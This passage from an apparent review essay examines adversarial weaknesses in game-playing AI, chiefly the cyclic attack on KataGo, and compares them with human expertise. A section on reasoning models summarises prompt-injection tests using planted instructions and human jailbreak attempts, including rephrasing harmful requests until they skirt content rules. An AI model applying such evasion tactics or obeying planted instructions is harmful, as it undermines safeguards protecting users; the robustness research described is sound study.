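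Nobody seems to have found the count itself inside a Go network. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traced how Leela Zero judges ladders, the diagonal chases described in the previous section, and found that a single channel early in the network was mostly responsible. The study suggests the cyclic attack as a good target for the same methods but does not examine it. More recently, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) broke the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero into features that people can interpret and traced how those features lead to a move. It confirmed some of the pathways by altering the features and checking what changed.

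Researchers could test Wu's theory the same way. They would look at the stones of a ring for a number that is higher than the true count and grows from layer to layer, then reduce that number and see whether KataGo starts defending. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried this on KataGo or Leela Zero.

### A network that can see the whole board at once

If the trouble comes from passing information between neighbours, a network that doesn't have to do so should be less vulnerable. One such network is a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches, in this case two points by two, and lets each patch draw directly on any other at every layer, however far away it is. Wu said in 2023 that a transformer might or might not do better, and that nobody Wu knew had tried one in Go.

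Tseng and colleagues then trained one, with 16 layers, by self-play. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans with 32,768 visits per move and better than them with 65,536. It reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer was still vulnerable. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games when the transformer had 65,536 visits. The adversary still captured loops, though these tended to contain smaller inner groups on a more crowded board.

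The attack still worked on 13-by-13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues also built a loop position on an 11-by-11 board that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits. These results are evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to process a shape covering half the board, because the transformer should then do much better on small boards, where the shapes are smaller. However, the 11-by-11 result is only one position, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge such positions correctly.

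The researchers also trained a small convolutional network by self-play in much the same way. The adversary they had prepared for the transformer beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited was not unique to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training and generally became more vulnerable as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play than the transformer, which may mean that transformers have a small advantage.

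Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability. That seems right if they mean that replacing convolution does not remove it. The result is much weaker evidence about whether faulty counting is the cause. A transformer can use information from every point directly, but it still has to learn to count each liberty once, and its training includes no more loops than KataGo's did.

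The experiment led the writer Gwern to withdraw an earlier speculation that convolutional networks might be inherently unable to see loops. Gwern did so in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the new work, where Wu's reply emphasized the data. Fights between large groups vary enormously, depending on such things as the size of the ring, whether it has an eye and whether the group inside is alive. Self-play explores the ordinary varieties reasonably well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to loops, and the network meets too few loops to learn about them separately.

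This keeps the part of Wu's original explanation that the transformer results did not contradict. Wu sees the same pattern in a blind spot unrelated to loops, which involves a rule against repeating earlier positions. The rule hardly ever affects the best move, but when it does, KataGo's raw evaluation stays the same whichever version of the rule is in force.

### Partial gains from a mixed network

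Transformers may still help when combined with convolutional blocks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ResTNet, a network that alternates the two kinds of block. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) For full-sized Go, the paper compares a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten are transformer blocks, both trained on a million games between strong human amateurs.

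| | Convolution only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in judging looped groups | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Games won against four older KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The error in the first row is for the network's prediction of who will own the loop's stones at the end of the game. The right answer is 1 or −1, and the prediction can be anywhere between them, so a network that always answered 0 would have an error of 1. On average, the convolutional network confidently predicted the wrong owner, and ResTNet was about as accurate as a network that always answered 0. ResTNet's average could come from a mixture of good predictions and terrible ones.

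The second row comes from 720 games, 30 from each of 24 starting positions that already contained a loop. A drop from 70% to 24% is a large improvement, but ResTNet has not been tested against an adversary trained to beat it. The fairer comparison is with the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built, which lost 2.5% of its games to an adversary that had not trained against it (starting from an empty board, and with search) and 78% to one that had.

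Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, but their experiment could not check this because their transformer also learned through self-play. Ju and colleagues trained their convolutional network entirely on human games, and it still misjudged loops badly, so it may be more informative than ResTNet. *Beyond the Board* mentions another possible cause, the strategic dynamics of Go itself.

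The network trained on human games is much weaker than KataGo and started from difficult positions, so it may have lost some of those games for ordinary reasons. Its errors about who owned the loops are harder to explain that way, and they suggest that self-play is not necessary for this weakness. Large loops are rare in human games too, so the one thing all these networks have in common is that they saw few of them in training.

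### Did KataGo nearly learn what a liberty is?

Liberties are about as basic as a concept in Go can be, so the LessWrong post originally titled *Go has been un-solved* treats KataGo's failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that the world divides so naturally into certain concepts that any capable learner, human or machine, will arrive at them. The post's author had been certain that strong Go programs understood liberties and living groups, because learning to see these had been much of the author's own progress as a player.

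A commenter on the post argued more precisely that, if the hypothesis is right, learners that get close to a natural concept should end up learning it, not settle on a slightly different one. Yet KataGo seemed to have settled on a concept "arbitrarily close to, and yet distinct from" the real one. It kept that concept through tens of millions of games, even though its input included information about liberties.

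Others thought KataGo had very nearly learned the natural concept, but not robustly. Wu's answer falls somewhere between these views. If the training games hardly ever distinguish two simple concepts, which one a network learns will depend on small differences in how easy they are to compute. On that view, the failure is mostly due to the games KataGo was trained on.

Another argument in the discussion was that KataGo's concepts are perhaps close enough to human ones for its mistake to make sense to us. People can explain the attack in ordinary Go terms, as a race to capture in which one side has misjudged a group. The adversary might instead have won through a long series of slightly odd moves that no human could summarise. This argument has some force, but KataGo could make a mistake we understand and still have a concept that is wrong in many places.

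The post's author saw that the answer depends on how many such errors KataGo has. It might have the right concepts with one or two bugs, which further training could remove, or it might have so many small errors that a new adversary could always find another. The results of a repair would differ between these cases. A player who understands that each empty point counts once can apply this to a ring of any size, wherever it is and whatever is inside it, but a network that has only memorised some dangerous rings will need more examples for each new kind.

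So far the evidence favours the second possibility. As KataGo's defences improved, the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained changed the size of the loop, its place on the board and the group inside it, and kept winning. To a human player these variations are almost the same problem, but Tseng and colleagues write that what the defending networks had learned did "not appear to generalize smoothly" from one to the next.

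## Why looking ahead does not correct the error

Before each move, KataGo can simulate thousands of continuations, so it doesn't have to rely on its network's first evaluation of a ring. If enough of those continuations included the capture, the search would find the danger in time to save the ring. But it usually finds the danger too late, because it rarely explores the moves that lead to the capture, and the network that misjudged the ring also evaluates most of the positions the search reaches.

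### How the search divides its visits

At each of KataGo's turns in a simulated line, the visit goes to whichever next position c has the highest total under the rule given earlier for the adversary's search:

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

As before, x is the position in which KataGo has to move, V(c) is the average evaluation from c onwards, and α is a constant. The prior, π(c), is the policy network's probability for the move to c. S(x) − 1 is the number of visits that have already continued past x, and S(c) is the number that have gone through c. The second term is a bonus for moves with few visits relative to their priors.

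Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose only one move saves the ring, and the policy network gives it a prior of 0.001 because capturing stones that look dead normally wastes a turn. Let α be 1.1. After 4,096 visits, none of them to this move, its bonus is

1.1 × 0.001 × √4,096 / (1 + 0) = 0.0704

or about 0.07, on a scale where a certain win is 1 and a certain loss is −1. (KataGo's real constant starts near 1 and grows slowly with the number of visits, so the real bonus would be somewhat larger.)

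Whether 0.07 is enough depends on V, but the search has no estimates for a move it has never tried. As Wang and colleagues explain, KataGo instead uses the average for x minus a penalty of β · √P, where P is the total prior of the moves already tried and β is another constant. If KataGo puts its chance of winning at 99%, the average for x is 0.98. With β at 0.1 and P close to 1, the saving move's total is 0.88 + 0.07 = 0.95. A favourite with a prior of 0.8 and 3,500 visits totals 0.98 + 0.016, just under 1, so the next visit goes to the favourite. The saving move is first tried only after about 10,000 visits.

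Even then, the network can't rate the position after the saving move much higher, because it already rates the current position as won. When all moves have the same V, the rule divides visits roughly in proportion to the priors, which would give the saving move about 10,000 visits out of ten million. KataGo would therefore still play the favourite unless the search found that the favourite loses.

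### Scoring the search with the same mistake

The favourite loses because White can go on to capture the ring, but the network scores every position before the capture as if the ring were safe. We can write its estimate for a position s as

V̂(s) = v(s) + b + e(s)

where v(s) is the true value, b is an error common to all positions that contain the ring, and e(s) is a random error that differs from one position to the next. Averaging over many positions shrinks the random part. If those errors were independent, 4,096 estimates would reduce them by a factor of 64. But averaging does nothing to b, however many estimates go into it.

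The shared error goes away once a simulated line reaches the capture, because the ring is then off the board and the network can evaluate what remains. Whether the search corrects the error therefore depends heavily on how many moves away the capture is. Suppose, again for illustration, that at every turn the search gives a tenth of its visits to the next move in the line that ends in the capture. It then first reaches the end of a three-move line after about 1,000 visits, a six-move line after about a million and an eight-move line after about 100 million. Chess programmers call a similar problem the horizon effect, in which the program misjudges a position because the decisive event lies just beyond the depth it searches.

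Wang and colleagues measured the length of the traps in two sets of 25 games that KataGo lost, counting the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the fastest possible capture of the ring. The traps averaged 6.4 moves when KataGo used 1,600 visits per move against an earlier version of the adversary, and 8.4 moves when it used ten million against the final version. Six of the traps in the first set were only three moves long, but none in the second was shorter than five. The final adversary had trained against heavier search and had probably learned to favour traps that more search would not reveal.

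KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning gives little warning, because it often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. In games that KataGo lost with 4,096 visits, its average prediction error stayed far above the level in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This confidence also affects the search, because KataGo rates a move that saves the ring almost the same as one that doesn't.

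### What more search achieves

In theory, enough search would solve the problem, because a neglected move's bonus keeps growing as visits to its parent accumulate, so the search eventually tries every move. In practice, the amount of search needed matters.

The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, 82% when it had a million and 72% when it had ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The fall from 97% is real, but it required a very large increase in search. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

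Win rates are also an imperfect measure of how well search finds the danger, because more search could lower the adversary's win rate in other ways. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better, which Wang and colleagues compare to a person avoiding poisonous mushrooms because they dislike all mushrooms.

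The first of these problems contributed to some of the adversary's losses. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and Pelrine found that it had thrown away a winning position in five of those nine. When the researchers gave it a more accurate simulation of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five. KataGo therefore resisted the attack at high visit counts partly because the adversary made mistakes.

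Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. When the researchers gave KataGo more search in those positions, it chose a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. More search helps, and half a million visits is practical for an important game.

However, these ten games were against the earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and had it search each one with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. These were hard cases, since KataGo had already failed in them with a million visits, but a billion is about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments.

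Even a short trap can take a lot of searching to find. One of the three-move traps defeated KataGo at a million visits, and KataGo found the right move only at 2.5 million. A board with 180 empty points allows about 5.7 million different sequences of three moves, so the network's guidance narrowed the search remarkably little in that position.

### Why some attacks fade with more search

Tseng and colleagues propose a measure for this kind of resistance. A program's inference-compute robustness against an opponent is the rate at which its win rate rises as it gets more computation per move. Inference means running a network after its training is over. The program's robustness against a set of opponents is the slowest of these rates. As a baseline, they play the program against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra computation helps much less against an adversary than against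 the copy, the program lacks inference-compute robustness.

None of the defended programs tested had strong robustness of this kind against its strongest adversaries. The programs did much better against some other adversaries, as the table shows for five kinds of cyclic attack on networks with additional training or defences.

| Attack | Adversary's win rate at lower search | Adversary's win rate at higher search |
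|---|---|---|
| Loop containing bamboo joints (the "atari" attack) | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |
| Loop built after passing in the opening | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 |
| Loop with nearly the same inner shape every time | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| Large, oblong loop | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 |
| Loop around a very small group | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 |

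The "gift" attack, which does not use a loop, won 91% of games against a victim using 512 visits, and it also won less often as its victim searched more. These adversaries used 600 visits of their own, but outsearching their victims was not the main reason the fading attacks worked. With no search at all, the atari, gift and opening-pass adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of their games against victims using 512 visits.

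The most likely explanation is the length of the trap. In the atari attack, the program connects two parts of its loop when it should capture something, and the adversary captures the whole loop on the next move. In the gift attack, the program gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. A search of a few thousand visits should often reach consequences this close. The strongest cyclic attacks put more moves between the mistake and the capture, and until the capture the value network still evaluates the position as a win for the program.

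This is an inference from examples, and Tseng and colleagues consider explanations that depend more on how the adversaries were trained. The atari and gift adversaries both started from an early version of the original adversary, which could not yet beat heavy search. Some of the more durable adversaries started from versions that could, which may have steered them away from fragile attacks. But the opening-pass adversary also started from a version that beat heavy search, and its attack still faded as search increased. The durable attacks also did not depend on a final round of training against very heavy search, since none of the adversaries in the table had trained against more than 1,024 visits in its latest round.

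### Counting again by another method

People examine far fewer positions than KataGo does, so deeper search can't explain why they would save the ring. Their advantage is that they can check a first impression by a method that doesn't depend on it. A player who is unsure about the ring can count each empty point next to it once and compare the total with the number of liberties of the stones inside. If the first impression was wrong because of something like the double-counting that Wu proposed, that error does not affect the new count.

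In the notation above, b is zero for the second method, or at least different from its value for the first. KataGo's search has no second method for judging groups, but it does have one for ladders, Wu's hand-written routine.

The player also has to notice that a recount is worthwhile. A huge ring with enemy stones inside and outside looks strange, which is a reason to slow down. The selection rule does not measure how unusual a position is. KataGo can give less weight to evaluations that its network estimates to be uncertain, and this option was on in Tseng and colleagues' experiments, but the uncertainty estimates come from the same network as the evaluations.

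This view of human thinking resembles what psychologists call dual-process theory. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) summarises the theory as holding that fast, associative judgement produces certain biases, which deliberate reasoning can override. People can correct this particular error with little effort by recounting, but a player who feels sure that the ring is safe may never recount, and one who does may do it carelessly.

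### Longer reasoning in language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can usually let them write more. Whether this extra thinking protects a model from misleading input seems to depend on whether the model has a sound basis for checking its first response.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging results, from tests of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, models now about two years old. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that an attacker had filled with material meant to make it answer 42. In another, the model had to find an answer on a web page that contained planted instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero,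 even though the researchers had not trained the models against them.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level, close to 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Longer reasoning helped little when the rule was unclear, because attackers could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rule.

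The arithmetic problem has a definite answer that the model can work out again, much as a player can recount liberties. Images are harder because an attack can corrupt what the model extracts from the picture before it starts reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of o1 that accepts images still misclassified 39% of a set of attacked pictures at its highest reasoning level, compared with 46% at the start.

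One proposal is that reasoning adds robustness only if training has already made the model's handling of attacked input fairly reliable. In one experiment, an attacker adjusted an image in small steps until the model misdescribed an object. As a defence, the prompt repeated a correct description of the object five times and told the model to follow the text if it conflicted with the image. This raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to only 7.4 for a model with no training against attacks, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for a model with extensive training against them.

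Repeating text in a prompt is only a crude substitute for reasoning, but McDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that reasons at length. Thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning significantly improved its accuracy on attacked images only after they had hardened the part that processes images. For a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the hardened model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times, while the original model's reasoning mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and led to the wrong answer. This result is the closest parallel to KataGo's search, where more computation also builds on a faulty evaluation.

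More reasoning can even make a model less reliable. Tong Wu (not KataGo's developer) and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, but the effect reverses if the attacker can see the reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that when the input contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and model tested. The comparison sorted five answers to each question by length, so confusion may have caused both the errors and some of the extra length. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, likewise associate extended reasoning with abandoning correct answers.

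Longer reasoning doesn't always make models less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as reasoning got longer, and studying the failures required specially built tasks. Models may also be poor at judging when to think for longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reasoned too much about easy problems and too little about hard ones.

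Kraishan tested the comparison with human deliberation directly, using 30 decision problems, seven models and 12,350 queries. One of the biases tested was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Bias did not reliably fall as the models reasoned for longer, and reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. But the test provides little evidence about long deliberation, because some of the models reasoned very little. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 reasoning tokens on average, whatever limit Kraishan set.

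Telling the models to restate every number in the problem before answering looked more promising than longer reasoning alone. When Kraishan added this instruction, anchoring fell on all five problems that tested it, though with so few problems the result is only suggestive (p = .057). Unlike longer reasoning alone, the instruction gave the models a specific check to carry out.

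## Agents in other games that rely on their opponent behaving normally

Researchers have found weaknesses like KataGo's in agents that play video games, simulated sports and cooperative games. Most of these agents act on their network's output without search, which makes it easier to work out what they rely on. Some rely on a shortcut feature, such as the colour of an object. Others rely on the other player behaving as usual, and in Pong that usual behaviour was the shortcut feature.

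### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. A player scores a point when the opponent misses, and the first to 21 wins. The scores below are the agent's points minus the opponent's, so they run from −21 to 21.

An agent can win at Pong by a wide margin while hardly using the ball's position. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, traced this to the computer opponent, whose paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle lags slightly, but its height still closely follows the ball's, with a correlation of 99.6% over 100,000 frames of random play.

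Researchers discovered the problem while building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents turn the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose a move by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the agent compared its paddle's vertical position with that of its opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

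To find out whether ordinary neural-network agents do the same, the researchers made the opposing paddle invisible but left its program unchanged. Both the readable agents and the ordinary ones fell to about the level of random play, so they must have needed to see the paddle. Heat maps can show which parts of the screen influence an agent, but not how the agent uses what it sees. Earlier maps of these agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that they were playing sensibly.

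Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opposing paddle from the readable agents' input and retraining them. The retrained agents could play whether or not the paddle was visible, and they averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for agents that could see it. The agents could learn from the ball everything they had learned from the paddle.

A second test left the opponent's paddle visible but made it stand still after returning the ball, until the agent had hit the ball back. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on several standard agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. DQN, which learns to estimate the future score from each action, dropped from a score of 19 to −15. PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, dropped from 18 to −15.

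However, the IMPALA agent, which has a more complex network, only dropped from 9 to 6. It was much worse than the others at ordinary Pong but seems to have been using the ball's position. Two more agents, trained with PPO on images with the background masked out and the objects marked, still scored 12 with the paddle standing still. So reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to this shortcut, even with the same learning method and the same opponent.

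### Easier games, lower scores

Pong was one of 17 Atari games that Blüml and colleagues tested, with about 30 variations in total. They made the variations by editing the memory of the running game, and mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty alone. Difficulty may explain why an agent does badly in a harder game, but if it does badly in an easier one, it was probably relying on something that the change took away.

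The table gives average scores before and after some of the changes, for PPO, IMPALA and a group of people.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opposing paddle stands still | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
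| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Breakout is the clearest example of an agent relying on a shortcut feature. The game has no opponent, and the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. PPO lost almost its entire score when two colours were changed, even though the rules and the best moves stayed the same. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. Crossing is trivial when the cars are stopped, but PPO mostly failed to cross and DQN scored 0. These agents had presumably learned to time their moves by the traffic.

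The failure in Kangaroo probably has a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching the monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues had already found that agents tend to stay there and punch. With the monkeys gone, such an agent has nothing left to do and scores 0. It learned the wrong goal from the points, which is a real fault but tells us little about how it copes with unfamiliar situations.

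Changing a game did not always hurt the agents. In StarGunner, a shooting game, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies held still. IMPALA handled the changes better than the other agents overall, but its performance still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

### How much the human players show

The human scores come from an online experiment, the only one in this section that tested people on the same changes as the agents. Blüml and colleagues analysed data from 128 people, who each played one game. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15. Average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chased the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

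To compare players of very different strength, the researchers calculated

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M is a player's score in the original game, M′ is the score in the changed game, and R and R′ are the scores of random play in each. Random play in Pong scores −20.6 in both versions. People went from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, an improvement of about 55%. PPO went from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a fall of about 85%.

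These percentages make the human result look better than it was. People in the experiment kept the skill they had, but most of them had little to begin with. They were losing heavily at Pong both before and after the change. In the changed game they averaged −12.2 and PPO averaged −15, and the margins of error overlap. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, a variant of DQN lost nearly two-thirds of its score but still made about twice as many points as the average person.

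The human players also had little time to pick up bad habits. They had played for half an hour at most before the change, while the agents had trained on 200 million frames, which is more than 900 hours of play at the console's normal speed. A person with 900 hours of practice against the same opponent might also learn to watch its paddle. Blüml and colleagues deliberately avoided professional players, who might do well at any video game, so the experiment included no skilled human players. The professional scores they cite are for the original games only.

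A smaller problem is that everyone played the changed version last, so some of the improvement could come from practice, although tiredness would have lowered scores. This matters most where the gains are small, as in Pong and Breakout. Practice is unlikely to explain the fivefold rise in Kangaroo scores.

Even so, the comparison suggests that a beginner who sees the ball turn red still knows it is the ball and can keep playing without retraining. PPO apparently did not treat the ball as an object that could change colour. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels were much less affected by new colours, but most still did badly when the changes affected gameplay.

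### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Several years before the Go attack, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an opponent could beat a trained agent by behaving strangely. The victims were simulated robots that competed in simple sports. Other researchers had trained them through self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. As in the later Go attack, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of each victim. They trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as its victim.

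In one of the games, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then changed the runner's input so that, whatever the adversary did, the runner's network received the position of an opponent standing at the start. The runner won 99% of its games against the adversary under this condition. Its network was otherwise unchanged, so it had been able to run to the line all along. The adversary had won by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in the way.

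This resembles the repair in Pong, but it made the runner worse against a normal blocker, which the runner needs to avoid. The blinded runner lost 78% of those games instead of 47%. Blinding may have hurt the runner more partly because the Pong agents trained without seeing the paddle, while nobody retrained the runner to run blind. But a runner also has good reason to watch a blocker, whereas a Pong player can do well without looking at the other paddle. The original runner's mistake was responding badly to positions that no ordinary blocker would take up.

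An ideal reasoner would never do worse for having more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help, but the runner lacked this ability. A person would probably see that an opponent lying on the ground some distance away was no threat, and run past. This is plausible, but Gleave and colleagues assumed it without testing people. Their experiment with the blinded runner did show that the game was easy to win.

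### When being odd is not enough

An unfamiliar opponent doesn't always throw these agents off. Gleave and colleagues tested them against one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move its joints at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in the blocking game and in sumo wrestling, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out.

The activity inside the victims' networks supports the same conclusion. The researchers built a statistical model of this activity during games against a normal opponent, then measured how unusual it became against others. The adversary produced the most unusual activity, but the random opponent produced activity nearly as unusual and still hardly ever won in two of the three games. The attack may require strange behavior, but usually only a particular kind works, which the adversary found through training.

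If a comparison of people and programs tested only odd opponents, most of the trained robots would have passed and might have seemed robust. In Pong, however, the agents' play collapsed when the opposing paddle stood still, because they depended on one particular habit of the opponent that was now missing.

The attack's success also depended on the game and the victim. In sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary could not lie down and instead knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches, less often than ordinary opponents did.

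The attack worked poorly on four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has more power when it controls more of what its victim observes, and the four-legged body has fewer joint positions to observe (15 numbers instead of 24). But this compares only two body types, and four-legged robots may also be harder to knock off balance.

Training the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, but it did so by lying where the runner would trip over it. The extra training seems to have reduced the runner's confusion, and the new adversary had to rely on physical contact.

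### Attacking a player that searches

None of the robots looked ahead, so their failures don't show whether the same approach works against a player that does. Timbers and colleagues had tried it on such a player before anyone attacked KataGo. They trained their own version of AlphaZero for chess and Go, then trained an opponent to find the best response to it. The opponent learned to exploit the AlphaZero agent. It ran a tree search and used the agent's policy network to predict the agent's moves, much as the adversary in the Go attack later did.

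The result shows that the basic method did not depend on anything peculiar to KataGo. But the victim was a replica of DeepMind's program, so the result does not show how exploitable the original was. The experiment also did not test a person in the victim's place.

Their poker experiments also show how much a learned attack can miss. Against a player that always calls (matches every bet), the attack found only 69% of the possible gain. An older method with hand-written poker rules found 99%, because its rules happened to assume such an opponent. Against a player that chose its actions at random, the learned attack found 99% and the older method 65%.

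Researchers can also look for weaknesses by changing the situation instead of the opponent's strategy. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched this way for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas by where the ball was, made small changes to the positions in each area, and kept the ones where TiZero did worst compared with other programs. One weakness it found involved the offside rule. This method is more like giving a player a series of difficult positions than finding an opponent who can steer the game towards them.

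### A partner who goes the other way round

In a cooperative game, an agent can fail even though its partner has no interest in beating it. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together by preparing and serving dishes. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that had learned through self-play in a small kitchen. It scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but 4.6 when paired with a partner that the researchers had trained to expose its weaknesses.

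A low score is easy to produce if the partner may do anything. The partner could stand in front of the plates all day, and no cook, however adaptable, would score well. That would be sabotage, and it would reveal nothing about the agent. Lauffer and colleagues therefore required the partner's strategy to make sense with somebody. If σ is the partner's strategy, the rule is

σ must be a best response to σ′, for at least one possible strategy σ′

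The partner must play in a way that it could not improve on with at least one possible teammate. Blocking the plates fails this test. In a game like Go, the rule doesn't exclude the most damaging attack, because whatever hurts the victim most is also the best response to the victim. The opponent in the cyclic attack plays terribly by ordinary standards, but its strategy is sensible against KataGo.

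The agent had learned to expect both cooks to walk clockwise around the kitchen, but its partner walked counterclockwise. Either direction works well if both cooks use it. When these two met, each waited for the other to get out of the way, and almost no dishes reached the customers.

This mistake differs from following the wrong paddle in Pong. A Pong player should follow the ball, whatever the opponent does. In the kitchen, the direction is only a convention, so the agent was reasonable to rely on it at first but wrong not to adjust when its partner turned out to have a different one.

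Self-play is also less likely to expose this problem in a cooperative game. In a competitive game, a copy that finds a flaw in the other copy wins more often, so training rewards both copies for finding flaws. Two cooks who share a score instead learn to avoid each other's flaws, because both lose points when either one fails. If moving in one direction causes a collision, for example, they soon stop trying it.

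Overcooked agents can fail without an adversary. Lauffer and colleagues paired agents that came from different training methods and had never trained together, and those from self-play often scored close to zero. In one kitchen, two groups of self-play agents were completely incompatible even though their training differed in only one setting. These agents struggled with competent but unfamiliar partners, whereas the robots mostly beat opponents that were merely odd.

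Two people who kept blocking each other in a kitchen would presumably remember the last collision, try something else, and sort it out within seconds, though the 4.6 result comes with no human score for comparison. The agents in these experiments choose each action from what they currently observe and keep no record of earlier events, so they cannot tell a repeated collision from a first one.

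## What human experts know and how they use it

Classic research on expertise, much of it about chess, attributes a master's skill largely to patterns the master has seen before. Trained networks also depend on familiar patterns, so this research doesn't easily explain why people would cope better than programs with strange opponents. If experts relied only on such patterns, an unfamiliar position should hurt their play as badly as a large ring of stones hurts KataGo's.

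### What a master sees in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players choose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and looked about as far ahead. But they quickly focused on good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time analyzing bad ones. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

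De Groot also showed players a position for about five seconds and had them rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and weaker players did much worse.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test with a master, a good amateur (rated Class A) and a beginner. They used positions from published games and random positions made by scattering the same pieces over the board. The table shows how the three players did on their first attempt.

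| | Master | Class A | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly, middle game (24 to 26 on the board) | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Pieces placed correctly, endgame (12 to 15 on the board) | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Chunks recalled per middle-game position | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
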